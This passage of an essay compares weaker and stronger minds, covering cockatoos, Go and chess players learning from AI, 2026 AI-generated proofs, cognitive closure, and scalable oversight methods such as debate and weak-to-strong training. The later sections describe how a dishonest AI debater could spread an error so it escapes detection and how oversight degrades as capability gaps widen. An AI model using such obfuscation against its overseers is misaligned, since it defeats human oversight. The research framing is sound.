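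Opening a bin is hard for a cockatoo. At Stanwell Park, south of Sydney, researchers marked more than 90 per cent of the local birds. Of the 114 they could identify, nine opened a bin and another 27 tried and failed. Nearly all the successful birds were males, which are heavier and tend to push other birds off the bins. An easier skill can spread much faster. In *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, experimenters trained four cockatoos to eat coloured almonds in the shell, and within ten days 349 birds from five neighbouring roosts were eating them.

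Residents tried to protect their bins but could not simply lock them, because the lid has to fall open when the rubbish truck tips the bin over. Audubon's *Wild Cockatoos and Humans Compete for a Rubbish Prize* reports on a second study, in which researchers inspected 3,283 bins and surveyed 1,134 people. They recorded more than 50 ways of protecting a bin, and 64 per cent of the people who used one had drawn on what others did or told them. The birds ignored rubber snakes. Bricks worked until the birds learned to push them off. Residents then wedged sticks or old shoes into the hinge or fixed a weight to the lid. According to Scientific American's *Cockatoos Work to Outsmart Humans in Escalating Garbage Bin Wars*, the most common reason people gave for changing their method was that cockatoos had got past the old one.

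The researchers call this a possible "innovation arms race", in which each species responds to the other with behaviour that its members learn from one another. The evidence that people do this is good, but nobody has yet shown that cockatoos learn from each other how to remove a brick. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, who studies tool use in cockatoos, told Audubon he would bet that each bird solves the problem for itself. The birds may also have reached their limit, since the researchers saw none of them get into a bin with one of the stronger protections. Barbara Klump, who led the study, told AFP that she expected people to win in the end (*Bin-opening cockatoos enter 'arms race' with humans*, 2022), but she called the outcome an open question in Live Science's *Tenacious 'trash parrots' locked in escalating 'arms race' with humans Down Under*.

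The cockatoos caught up with people in one contest, for control of a bin's contents, but lost much of that gain wherever someone pushed a stick through a hinge. Klump doubts that the contest will make cockatoos any smarter. It also isn't a fair measure of what people can do, because most residents give the problem very little thought, and some relax as soon as the birds go elsewhere.

Cockatoos can work drinking fountains as well as open bins. *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population* (Klump, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes birds in western Sydney that drink from a public fountain by gripping the handle and lowering their weight to turn it. Over 44 days, cameras recorded 525 attempts, of which 41 per cent succeeded. The success rate did not rise during that time. These two skills suggest that cockatoos have a general ability to solve mechanical problems and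 that cities give them more chances to use it. If so, they may be using more of the capacity they already had, which would be a modest form of catch-up. But no one has measured how much of it they used before there were bins and taps.

### The gorilla problem

Some AI researchers think people could end up in the position of these animals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people are more intelligent, so the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

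The cases in this section support part of the comparison rather well. They show that a more capable party can do great harm to a weaker one without hostility, and even without noticing. The brewery made a bottle to suit its customers, and the bottle harmed beetles until the brewery changed it. The animals' own efforts also matter, as the cockatoos show, but mostly within limits that people haven't bothered to tighten.

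The comparison is weaker on how the stronger party came about, because animals did not build humans. Russell remarks that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to people, but they had no say in what their descendants would want. The developers of an AI system choose how to train it, can test it before they release it and can decide not to build it. This is a large advantage if they know how to give the system goals they would be content to live with, but if they don't, their position is closer to that of the gorillas' ancestors.

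Animals also can hardly bargain with people. Klump, Walter and colleagues mention one exception, the long-tailed macaques that barter with humans for food. The macaques can do this because they have something that people want back, but they trade on the spot and can't negotiate a treaty about their forest. People could make agreements with a machine that understood them, and could write laws that apply to its owners. But an agreement protects the weaker side only as long as the stronger side gains by keeping it or loses by breaking it.

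The third difference is language. An elephant can tell who is speaking but can't ask what that person intends. People can ask a language model what it intends and get an answer in plain English. This gives them a source of information that no wild animal has, but it also exposes them to verbal deception, which animals don't face. Sydney residents who tried to deceive cockatoos had only rubber snakes and plastic owls, which the birds soon ignored.

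## Go players and mathematicians working with stronger machines

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. People can't ask such a program what it intends, as they can with a language model, so professional players had to learn mostly from its moves. Other superhuman programs followed by 2017, and players began to study with them. Records of professional games go back decades, which makes Go one of the few fields where researchers can compare what experts did before and after a much stronger mind arrived.

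### Professional play before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because people seem to learn most from AI in the early part. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after either one. The decision quality index is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo gives its own move a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 52 per cent, the player scores 97.

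The index hardly rose in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory. After 2016 and 2017 it rose sharply. The analysis compares players with their own record in other years, so the arrival of stronger newcomers can't explain the rise. The average gain was about 0.6 points per move. That sounds small, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so by move 60 the player would have given away something like 18 percentage points less than before. (This is only a rough guide, because losses in winning chances don't simply add up.)

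Players also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier recorded game, and subtracted its move number from 60, so a game that first departs from known sequences at move 10 scores 50. This novelty score tends to fall over the decades, because every game added to the records makes it harder to play something new early on, but it jumped after 2016.

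Before AlphaGo, the first new move of a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, so departing from known play was usually a small mistake. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, because new moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. Shin and colleagues do not claim that originality caused the better play, and they couldn't establish that from their data. Another possible explanation is that players became more original because they understood the game better.

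All professionals could use the programs, so there is no group without AI to compare them with. But the rise came so suddenly after a long flat stretch that the programs probably played a significant part in it.

### Did the players only memorise?

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had learned from the machine or only memorised its moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's first choice. When the researchers removed these, the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016 by a similar amount.

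Moves 21 to 50 improved too. Players can't have memorised the best replies at that stage, because by move 21, 99 per cent of games have departed from every earlier game. Players also made better moves just after an opponent had left the program's preferred sequence, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

To test whether players' new moves were original, the researchers had a program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the records, as if they had been played just before AlphaGo's victory. The trend hardly changed, although many of the supposedly new moves would have counted as old if players had been repeating the program's discoveries.

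These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorising, but not every kind. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of another program the player had studied. A board can also be new as a whole but familiar in one corner. Go players have long memorised corner sequences, which can still be useful at move 30. Memory for these smaller patterns probably explains some of the improvement. But players still have to judge which pattern suits a new board, as do people who learn from human teachers.

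### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach experts a machine's ideas directly. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself rather than imitating human games, and so might have found ideas that people had missed. Any such ideas would be somewhere in the huge set of numbers inside its network. The later published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for them to looking for a needle in a haystack.

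AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many continuations, preferring one and rejecting others. For each position along the preferred line and along a weaker one, the researchers recorded the numbers inside the network. They then looked for a list of weights, one for each number, that would give every position on the preferred line a higher total than its counterpart on the weaker line. Convex optimisation, a standard technique, finds such a list while keeping most weights at zero.

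Suppose the network had only three internal numbers, which are (2, 5, 1) in a position on the line AlphaZero prefers and (2, 1, 2) in the corresponding position on the other line. Multiplying them by the weights (0, 1, 0) and adding the results gives totals of 5 and 1, so the total separates the two lines. If the same weights also give high totals in other positions where AlphaZero plays in a similar way, they may represent a concept, though they come without a name or an explanation.

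Next, the researchers discarded most of the candidates. They took a weaker version of AlphaZero, trained it on positions where a candidate's total was especially high, and checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. If it didn't, they dropped the candidate as unteachable. They also dropped candidates that they could reconstruct just as well from the network's responses to human games as from its responses to AlphaZero's own games, because people probably knew those ideas already.

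Four chess grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first solved positions that represented a concept, which gave a baseline. The researchers then showed them how AlphaZero would have continued in those positions. Finally, the grandmasters solved new positions that represented the same concept. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The last set of positions was new, so the grandmasters couldn't have succeeded by remembering the answers. But there were only four of them. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one out of every 16 such studies. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The players might have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong in these puzzles, which would raise their scores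 without teaching them any particular concept. The improvement also might not carry over to tournaments, where players get no warning that a position contains something unusual.

By discarding whatever a weaker network couldn't learn, the researchers kept the most teachable part of AlphaZero's knowledge. The grandmasters' success therefore doesn't show how much of the rest people could learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason for caution. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of a different grandmaster-level chess network, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its best play.

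### The mathematics releases of 2026

A mathematician gets more from a stronger machine than a Go player does, because a proof is supposed to contain the reasons for its conclusion. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, presenting them as progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed full solutions to roughly 6 per cent of those attempted.

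The proofs were quick to produce. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's figures, which put the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, one copy running without a break would take about 1,100 hours, or less than seven weeks, to produce all 372, not counting failed attempts. Outsiders can't check this yet. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

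Some of the proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI can write an argument precisely enough for software to check each step. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) gives OpenAI's count as 300 main results with Lean versions among 719 manuscripts, about 42 per cent. A valid Lean proof may still prove the wrong statement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean file mistakenly counted every odd number as prime, the proof would be trivial and worthless but would still pass the software's check. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

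OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that one. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they regard as normal in research mathematics. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions, which are more than half of the total.

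The clearest outside confirmations came in November and concern two other proofs. One is a partial solution to the Yang–Mills problem, which is to give a central theory of particle physics a rigorous mathematical basis. OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists, who checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the first half of the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee accepted the result on 10 November. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language.

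The other proof is of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it working with the company's model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he released 17 million lines of Lean and no traditional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that every step had passed several proof-checking programs, but they expected to spend months finding out how the proof works.

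Mathematicians can now know that a theorem is true well before anyone can explain why. In these two cases software did most of the checking, even though checking a proof may be easier than finding one.

### Reading proofs faster than anyone can absorb them

Two days after the October release, the website Proofs and Prompts began collecting mathematicians' first reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Henry Bradford wrote that his chief feelings were "disorientation and bewilderment", as if events had moved so far ahead that nobody could know how to respond. Xiaolei Wu found that the list included almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had expected this about a year later. Henry Wilton cared about at least 13 of the problems and thought that checking the proofs and trying to digest them would take months.

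How much work this takes depends partly on how well the model writes. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, quoted in Infobae, called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician's colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his own favourite problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to improve the exposition and citations in future releases. Better writing would presumably remove some of the difficulty, but how much is unclear.

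Bradford described feeling disoriented, but nobody has shown that mathematicians have done worse mathematics since 6 October. The contributors chose to write, and did so within days of the news, so their reactions may not be typical or last long.

The number theorist Dongryul Kim has already adapted by using one of the October results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture (a famous problem in geometry). According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article from late November, the result spared him several technical complications. But the proof was still unverified, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it. Mathematicians often rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, but they can normally assume that the author understood the proof. In this case, there may be no one who understands it.

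Other proofs should be easier to absorb, because they are made of familiar parts. Roman Sauer recognised that the solutions to two very different problems contained a construction he had often used. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the machine's advantage was closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to an intelligence of a different quality, and a person with enough time should be able to understand the whole proof.

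A person may have proved the Riemann hypothesis independently. Alessandro Maria Masullo circulated a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through the draft.

### Motivation and skill

Shin and colleagues quote Lee Sedol's first reaction to AlphaGo in 2016, when he said that he needed time to adjust to its style and that "I must study Go more". But he retired in 2019, and said that the arrival of AI had made him realise he would not be at the top even if he became the best human player, because there was now something that no one could defeat.

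His retirement is evidence of a loss, apparently of motivation. He did not say that AlphaGo had made him play worse, and the professionals who carried on were playing better than before. Mathematicians could also lose motivation without losing ability. Bradford worries most that talented young people will no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the subject.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot abnormal growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with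 648 done without AI in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the drop and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. Zhou mentions a possible explanation from another experiment, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had such a tool.

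The study is weaker than its headline result suggests. It was observational, and the later patients differed from the earlier ones in several ways. The researchers adjusted for these, but there may have been other differences. They also didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another study of such tools, concludes instead that doctors may learn from them over time.

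Even if the loss of skill is real, patients might be better off on the days when the AI is running. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when using AI and 36.7 per cent without it. Some of the doctors working without AI might have become worse through using it on other days, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining how each trial was done.

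The Polish doctors and the Go players had help at different times. Go professionals study with a program but must play tournament games alone, so they can use only what they have learned from it. Colonoscopy AI helps during the task, so doctors can succeed without learning anything from it. This may explain why the Go players seem to have improved at playing unaided while the doctors may have got worse at working without AI, but it is only a guess because the tasks differ in many other ways.

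### Winning more, explaining more and narrowing the gap

People who learn from a stronger machine may win more, explain more or come closer to the machine's level, but one of these gains doesn't necessarily bring the others. In professional Go, every win for one player is a loss for another. If all players improved equally by learning from AlphaGo, their shares of wins would stay the same, and the improvement wouldn't be visible from tournament results alone.

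The quality index avoids this problem by measuring every player against the same program. By that measure, professionals did narrow the gap, and much of the change came within a few years. But the index covers only the first 60 moves, and a narrower gap doesn't mean people could now win a match against the program.

The evidence from Go and chess doesn't show much about whether players can explain what they learned from the machines. The Go records contain moves without reasons, and the grandmasters' scores measure only whether they found AlphaZero's moves. A player may have a better sense of what to do without being able to explain it, as often happens with skills people learn from examples. Researchers could test understanding by asking a grandmaster to explain a new concept to a player who has never seen AlphaZero's moves, then checking whether that player improves.

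In mathematics the opposite can happen, with human understanding growing while the gap to the machine widens. Someone who spends six months on one of the October proofs may understand it completely and explain it to students, and the field would know more. But the model needed only about three hours of computing for the average result. By the time mathematicians have digested the first few hundred, it or its successors may have produced thousands more.

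## Whether a weaker mind can understand or check a stronger one

A mathematician who falls behind a machine can still hope to understand any single proof, given enough months, provided a human mind can grasp the machine's ideas. Some philosophers think a stronger mind could have ideas that no person could ever grasp, while others think this is impossible. Even if such ideas exist, people might be able to check the stronger mind's answers without understanding how it reached them.

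### The argument for cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory or a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory or property. A rat may be closed to something that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey to something that people can. Presumably no monkey could form the concept of an electron.

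McGinn's first premise is that minds, like bodies, are products of biology and so have particular strengths and blind spots. His second is that something can be real even if a given mind can't conceive of it. Infrared light, for example, is as real as visible light, even though humans can't see it. He adds that nothing guarantees that humans are an exception, so there may be true theories we can't understand.

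Other philosophers had reached similar conclusions. Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Thomas Nagel argued that the world may have properties that people can never grasp, and Jerry Fodor called human minds epistemically bounded. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, his review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, Fodor writes that people may not be smart enough to explain consciousness, or may be smart in the wrong way, though he suspects the two are the same. More capacity would help with the first problem, but perhaps not with the second.

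So far this is only a claim about what is possible, and it is hard to dispute. McGinn goes further and argues that people are in fact unable to grasp how brains produce conscious experience. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. Introspection can't reveal this property, because it shows people their experiences but not how they depend on the brain.

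He also uses the example of bats, which find their way by echoes. He argues that someone who fully understood how a bat's brain produces its experiences would have to know what those experiences are like. But he thinks people can't know this, because they have no such experiences. So people seem unable to understand at least that part of the theory.

McGinn later proposed a more general reason. People understand things by dividing them into parts and finding laws that connect the parts, and he doesn't think this method can explain consciousness.

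### Why an unsolved problem may still be open

People have failed to explain consciousness for a long time, but the problem may still be within human ability. McGinn himself calls the long failure suggestive but not conclusive. He also cites John Locke, who believed in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter was forever beyond human minds, and he grants that Locke now seems to have been wrong. This example counts against McGinn, who may likewise be underestimating what later researchers can explain.

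People may also be unable to answer some questions they can ask. Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, distinguishes minds that can ask a question but never answer it from minds that can't even ask it. A dog, for example, can't ask a question about palindromes. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never find the answer because it could never think of atoms.

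McGinn's later essay *Interrogative Closure* suggests that people may also be somewhere between the two, close to asking the right question about mind and body but not quite able to formulate it. He compares them to a child who asks why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday and doesn't notice that anything is wrong with the question. If adults can be in the same position, their ability to put a problem into words is weak evidence that they can solve it.

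Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. A mind might be unable to produce a true theory, or it might have the true theory but never find it intuitive. They argue that McGinn needs to show the first but gives evidence only of the second, such as people's bewilderment when they think about consciousness. A theory can be true without making intuitive sense, and the reverse. A physicist can calculate correctly with quantum mechanics while finding it impossible to picture, and someone can fully grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, although it is false.

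This is a good objection to McGinn's claim about consciousness, but it doesn't show that human minds can understand everything. It also offers limited comfort to people facing a superintelligence. They might be able to adapt without understanding, by writing down its theory and using it, as mathematicians can now rely on a machine-checked theorem that nobody can explain.

### The argument that all minds have the same range

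In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch argues that a person can think anything a machine can think, so machines could never be to people as people are to insects. He reasons that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can do whatever any other computer can do, given enough time and memory. Human brains have such a set, he says, so they differ from machines only in speed and memory, and technology can remove both differences.

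The argument depends on the first premise, because if a brain did something beyond computation, a computer might not be able to replace it, or the brain might do things no computer could. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch defends this premise by arguing that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. He takes the comparison between minds and programs literally.

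The argument also concerns software. An ordinary laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it would need the right program to understand everything that people understand. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He thinks any mind that creates explanations, biological or artificial, must work in fundamentally the same way. If so, a stronger mind has no other method that could lead it to a different kind of explanation.

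The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about this in *David Deutsch*. Deutsch mentioned the astronomer Martin Rees's view that extraterrestrials might understand things beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Perhaps the extraterrestrials' brains have special hardware for it. Deutsch replied that any such hardware would be connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. He argued that an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it, so engineers could in principle give a person the missing ability.

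He guesses that someone could transfer a human mind's program into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks doing so would be highly immoral. Unlike Cantlon and Piantadosi, he doesn't think capacity explains much of the difference between apes and people. He accepts that apes have far less memory, but he doesn't think people normally use all of theirs.

Patel doubted this, pointing out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey and asking whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, except in cases of brain damage, the obstacle is what people have learned and want to learn. Patel thought differences in people's brains were a simpler explanation, especially since identical twins who grow up apart have similar IQ scores. Deutsch replied that adults might treat both twins alike because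 of some trait that nobody has identified. This is possible, but Deutsch's theory becomes hard to test if he can always appeal to an unknown trait.

### When time and memory run out

Deutsch concedes that some problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, may require more time or memory than a universal mind will ever have. For 30 cities, there are about 4.4 × 10^30 possible round trips. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would take about 10,000 times the present age of the universe. Better methods easily solve problems of this size without checking every route, so finding a better method can help more than a huge increase in speed.

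A commenter in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argued that finite memory is a difference in kind. A true universal computer has unlimited memory and can run any program, while a brain has limited memory and can't be wiped and restarted. If an explanation requires holding more items in mind at once than a brain can, that brain can't grasp it as a whole. Pencil and paper help, as they do with long division, but the person still has to see how the parts fit together.

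Another commenter objected that carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. A kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the rules for combining "and", "or" and "not". But the child wouldn't know what the exercise was for and couldn't work out the rules again after forgetting them. Similarly, someone might follow every step of a superintelligence's reasoning on paper and still be unable to say what it was about.

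The commenter accepted that a person whose brain slowly gained new hardware might come to understand anything. But that person could not necessarily explain it to their former self. Deutsch's promise that technology will remove the differences therefore applies to people who gain capacity and does little for those who don't.

McGinn and Deutsch could both be partly right. Perhaps humans could in principle understand any explanation, but some are too long for any actual person to absorb. For someone deciding today whether to trust a machine's advice, an explanation that would take ten thousand years to learn is as useless as one that nobody could ever learn.

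### Minds that differ in other ways

In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) tries to describe a mind that is superior to ours in a way that no increase in speed, size or number could achieve. He agrees with McGinn that a limitation of the human mind prevents people from settling questions about consciousness. He attributes this limitation to a deep, evolved habit of treating the self as separate from the world, rather than to a missing concept. The habit, he argues, leads people to ask what consciousness really is, as though there were a hidden fact to discover.

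An AI need not inherit this habit. Shanahan imagines creatures that regularly split in two and merge with one another, keeping as many of their memories as possible, with enough time in between to reason and do science. They could still wonder whether their senses were deceiving them, but they would find it more natural to conclude only that there is thought, rather than "I think, therefore I am", as Descartes did. Questions about whether a particular self had survived would mean little to them.

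The minds of Shanahan's creatures differ in kind from ours, but they aren't clearly a case of closure. Shanahan describes the creatures in ordinary English, and he allows that a few people may have reached something like their condition after decades of mental training. A person can apparently understand this way of thinking and still be unable to adopt it. He also admits that we may lack the concepts to understand all the alternatives.

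Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the intelligence of today's machines "strange" because it combines superhuman ability at some tasks with failures at others that most people find easy. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel an image by altering the image so slightly that people see no change. Later experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing.

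On this view, neither party is weaker at everything. A person might notice at a glance that a program has mistaken a strawberry for a toy poodle, even if the program is better overall at recognising images. This gives human checkers an advantage, but only with errors they can recognise. It also makes a machine's record harder to interpret, because a machine whose work is otherwise good can still make a ridiculous mistake, even after a thousand good answers.

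### Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it

It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn until one divides 8051 evenly, which first happens at the twenty-third prime, 83. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can find the answer much faster. But anyone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with a single multiplication.

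The gap between checking factors and finding them grows with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, plus some adding. Recovering them from their product by trying every prime could take more than 10^97 divisions. Faster methods exist, but no known method is practical on ordinary computers when the product is large enough. So a person with a pencil could check an answer they could never have found.

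A stronger mind can sometimes make other claims easier to check as well. Suppose it says that 8051 has no prime factor smaller than 83. Checking this directly would mean trying all 22 smaller primes. But 8051 is 83 × 97, so a checker who accepts the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way needs only to confirm that 83 and 97 are prime. This takes eight small divisions, by 2, 3, 5 and 7 for each number.

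Many important questions have no known shortcut of this kind. For example, a chess program's move wins by force only if it works against every possible reply. With 30 possible replies each turn, there are 24.3 million sequences of replies over five turns, even if the program supplies all its own moves. It is similarly hard to check that a piece of software will never do harm, because tests cover only the situations someone thought to try.

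Forecasts are also hard to check. If a machine recommends an economic policy for the next 30 years, people can check the outcome only when it is too late to choose differently, and even then they won't know what would have happened under another policy. When a machine recommends a goal, such as a longer life rather than a freer one, people may not agree on any test of whether it is right.

Even a successful check may prove less than it seems to. As with the mathematics releases, the checker must also confirm that the machine answered the right question.

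### Debate between strong systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two strong AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If so, the judge could reach the right answer even if it couldn't work it out alone.

An invented example shows how this could save effort. A machine claims to have added up 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to repeat the sum. A second machine disputes the total. The first machine must then state a total for each half of the list. The judge checks that these two add up to the original claim, and the second machine picks the half it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds only one number is left, which the judge can look up. The judge has done ten additions and one lookup instead of the 1,023 additions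 needed for the full sum.

This works only if the second machine knows which half is wrong. In a more complicated argument, a dishonest debater might spread an error over so many steps that even an equally strong opponent couldn't locate it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by having one debater divide the claim into parts and the other estimate how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the exact flaw. Their result is mathematical and assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in those estimates.

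Early experiments with language models tested a simpler situation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models defend different answers to a question about a story. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge could not see it. Both human judges and weaker models chose the right answer more often after a debate than without one.

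The debaters in this experiment mainly had more information than the judge, rather than more intelligence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped weak judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use debate with a superintelligence, because quoting a text gives the judge missing information but doesn't make the judge more capable.

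Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the gap in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger system affects oversight. They treated oversight as a game between the two and had models of different abilities play several such games, including debate and one in which the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in computer code. Overseers generally did worse as the gap grew, but how much worse depended heavily on the game. A method that works across a small gap may therefore not be safe across a large one.

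### Weak-to-strong training

Another approach is to have the weaker mind teach the stronger one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To simulate people supervising a system more capable than themselves, they trained a strong language model on a much weaker model's answers, which were often wrong. The strong model typically did better than the weaker one, but usually worse than it would have if trained on correct answers.

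A student can surpass its teacher in this way because it already knows a good deal from earlier training. If it can already recognise a correct answer, the teacher's examples mostly show it which of its abilities to use. It may then ignore some of the teacher's random mistakes, but it is more likely to copy mistakes that follow a pattern, because the pattern looks like part of the task.

Researchers measure the result by how much of the performance gap the student recovers. Suppose the teacher scores 60 on a test, and the strong student would score 90 if trained on correct answers. If the student scores 75 after learning from the teacher, it has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half of the gap. This fraction describes the student's performance on one task, and the teacher becomes no more capable.

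Researchers can calculate this fraction only if they know the correct answers. They have them for today's tests, but nobody would have them for questions that only a superintelligence could answer. People would then have to guess from easier questions whether their teaching had worked. The OpenAI results give some reason for caution about such guesses, because the method did much less well when the model had to learn which chatbot replies people prefer. That task is closer to the judgements people would want a superintelligence to make.

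### Governing a more capable mind

An institution that oversees a powerful system has to check its answers, decide what it may do, and stop it when necessary. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that political theories of how to do this assume, without having needed to say so, that those who govern and those they govern have minds of roughly the same kind. Rost calls this cognitive comparability.

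He finds the assumption in several well-known theories. According to John Rawls, a government must be able to justify its power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, so citizens must be able to follow those reasons. According to Philip Pettit, people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used, so they need to be able to recognise and contest arbitrary decisions. Joseph Raz requires less understanding. He thinks an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it, whether or not they understand its reasoning, but they still have to be able to judge its record.

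Rost applies these theories to an imaginary superintelligence with a limited role, such as checking that states keep to a treaty. He assumes that human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and that it tries to do its job. He finds that the arrangement still fails four of his six tests, for reasons that don't depend on its details. Two of the problems are that the system's mandate would tend to grow as people saw how well it performed, and that everyone would depend on a single system that might fail. These might have practical solutions. The other two, which concern public justification and uncontrolled power, would in his view require new political theory.

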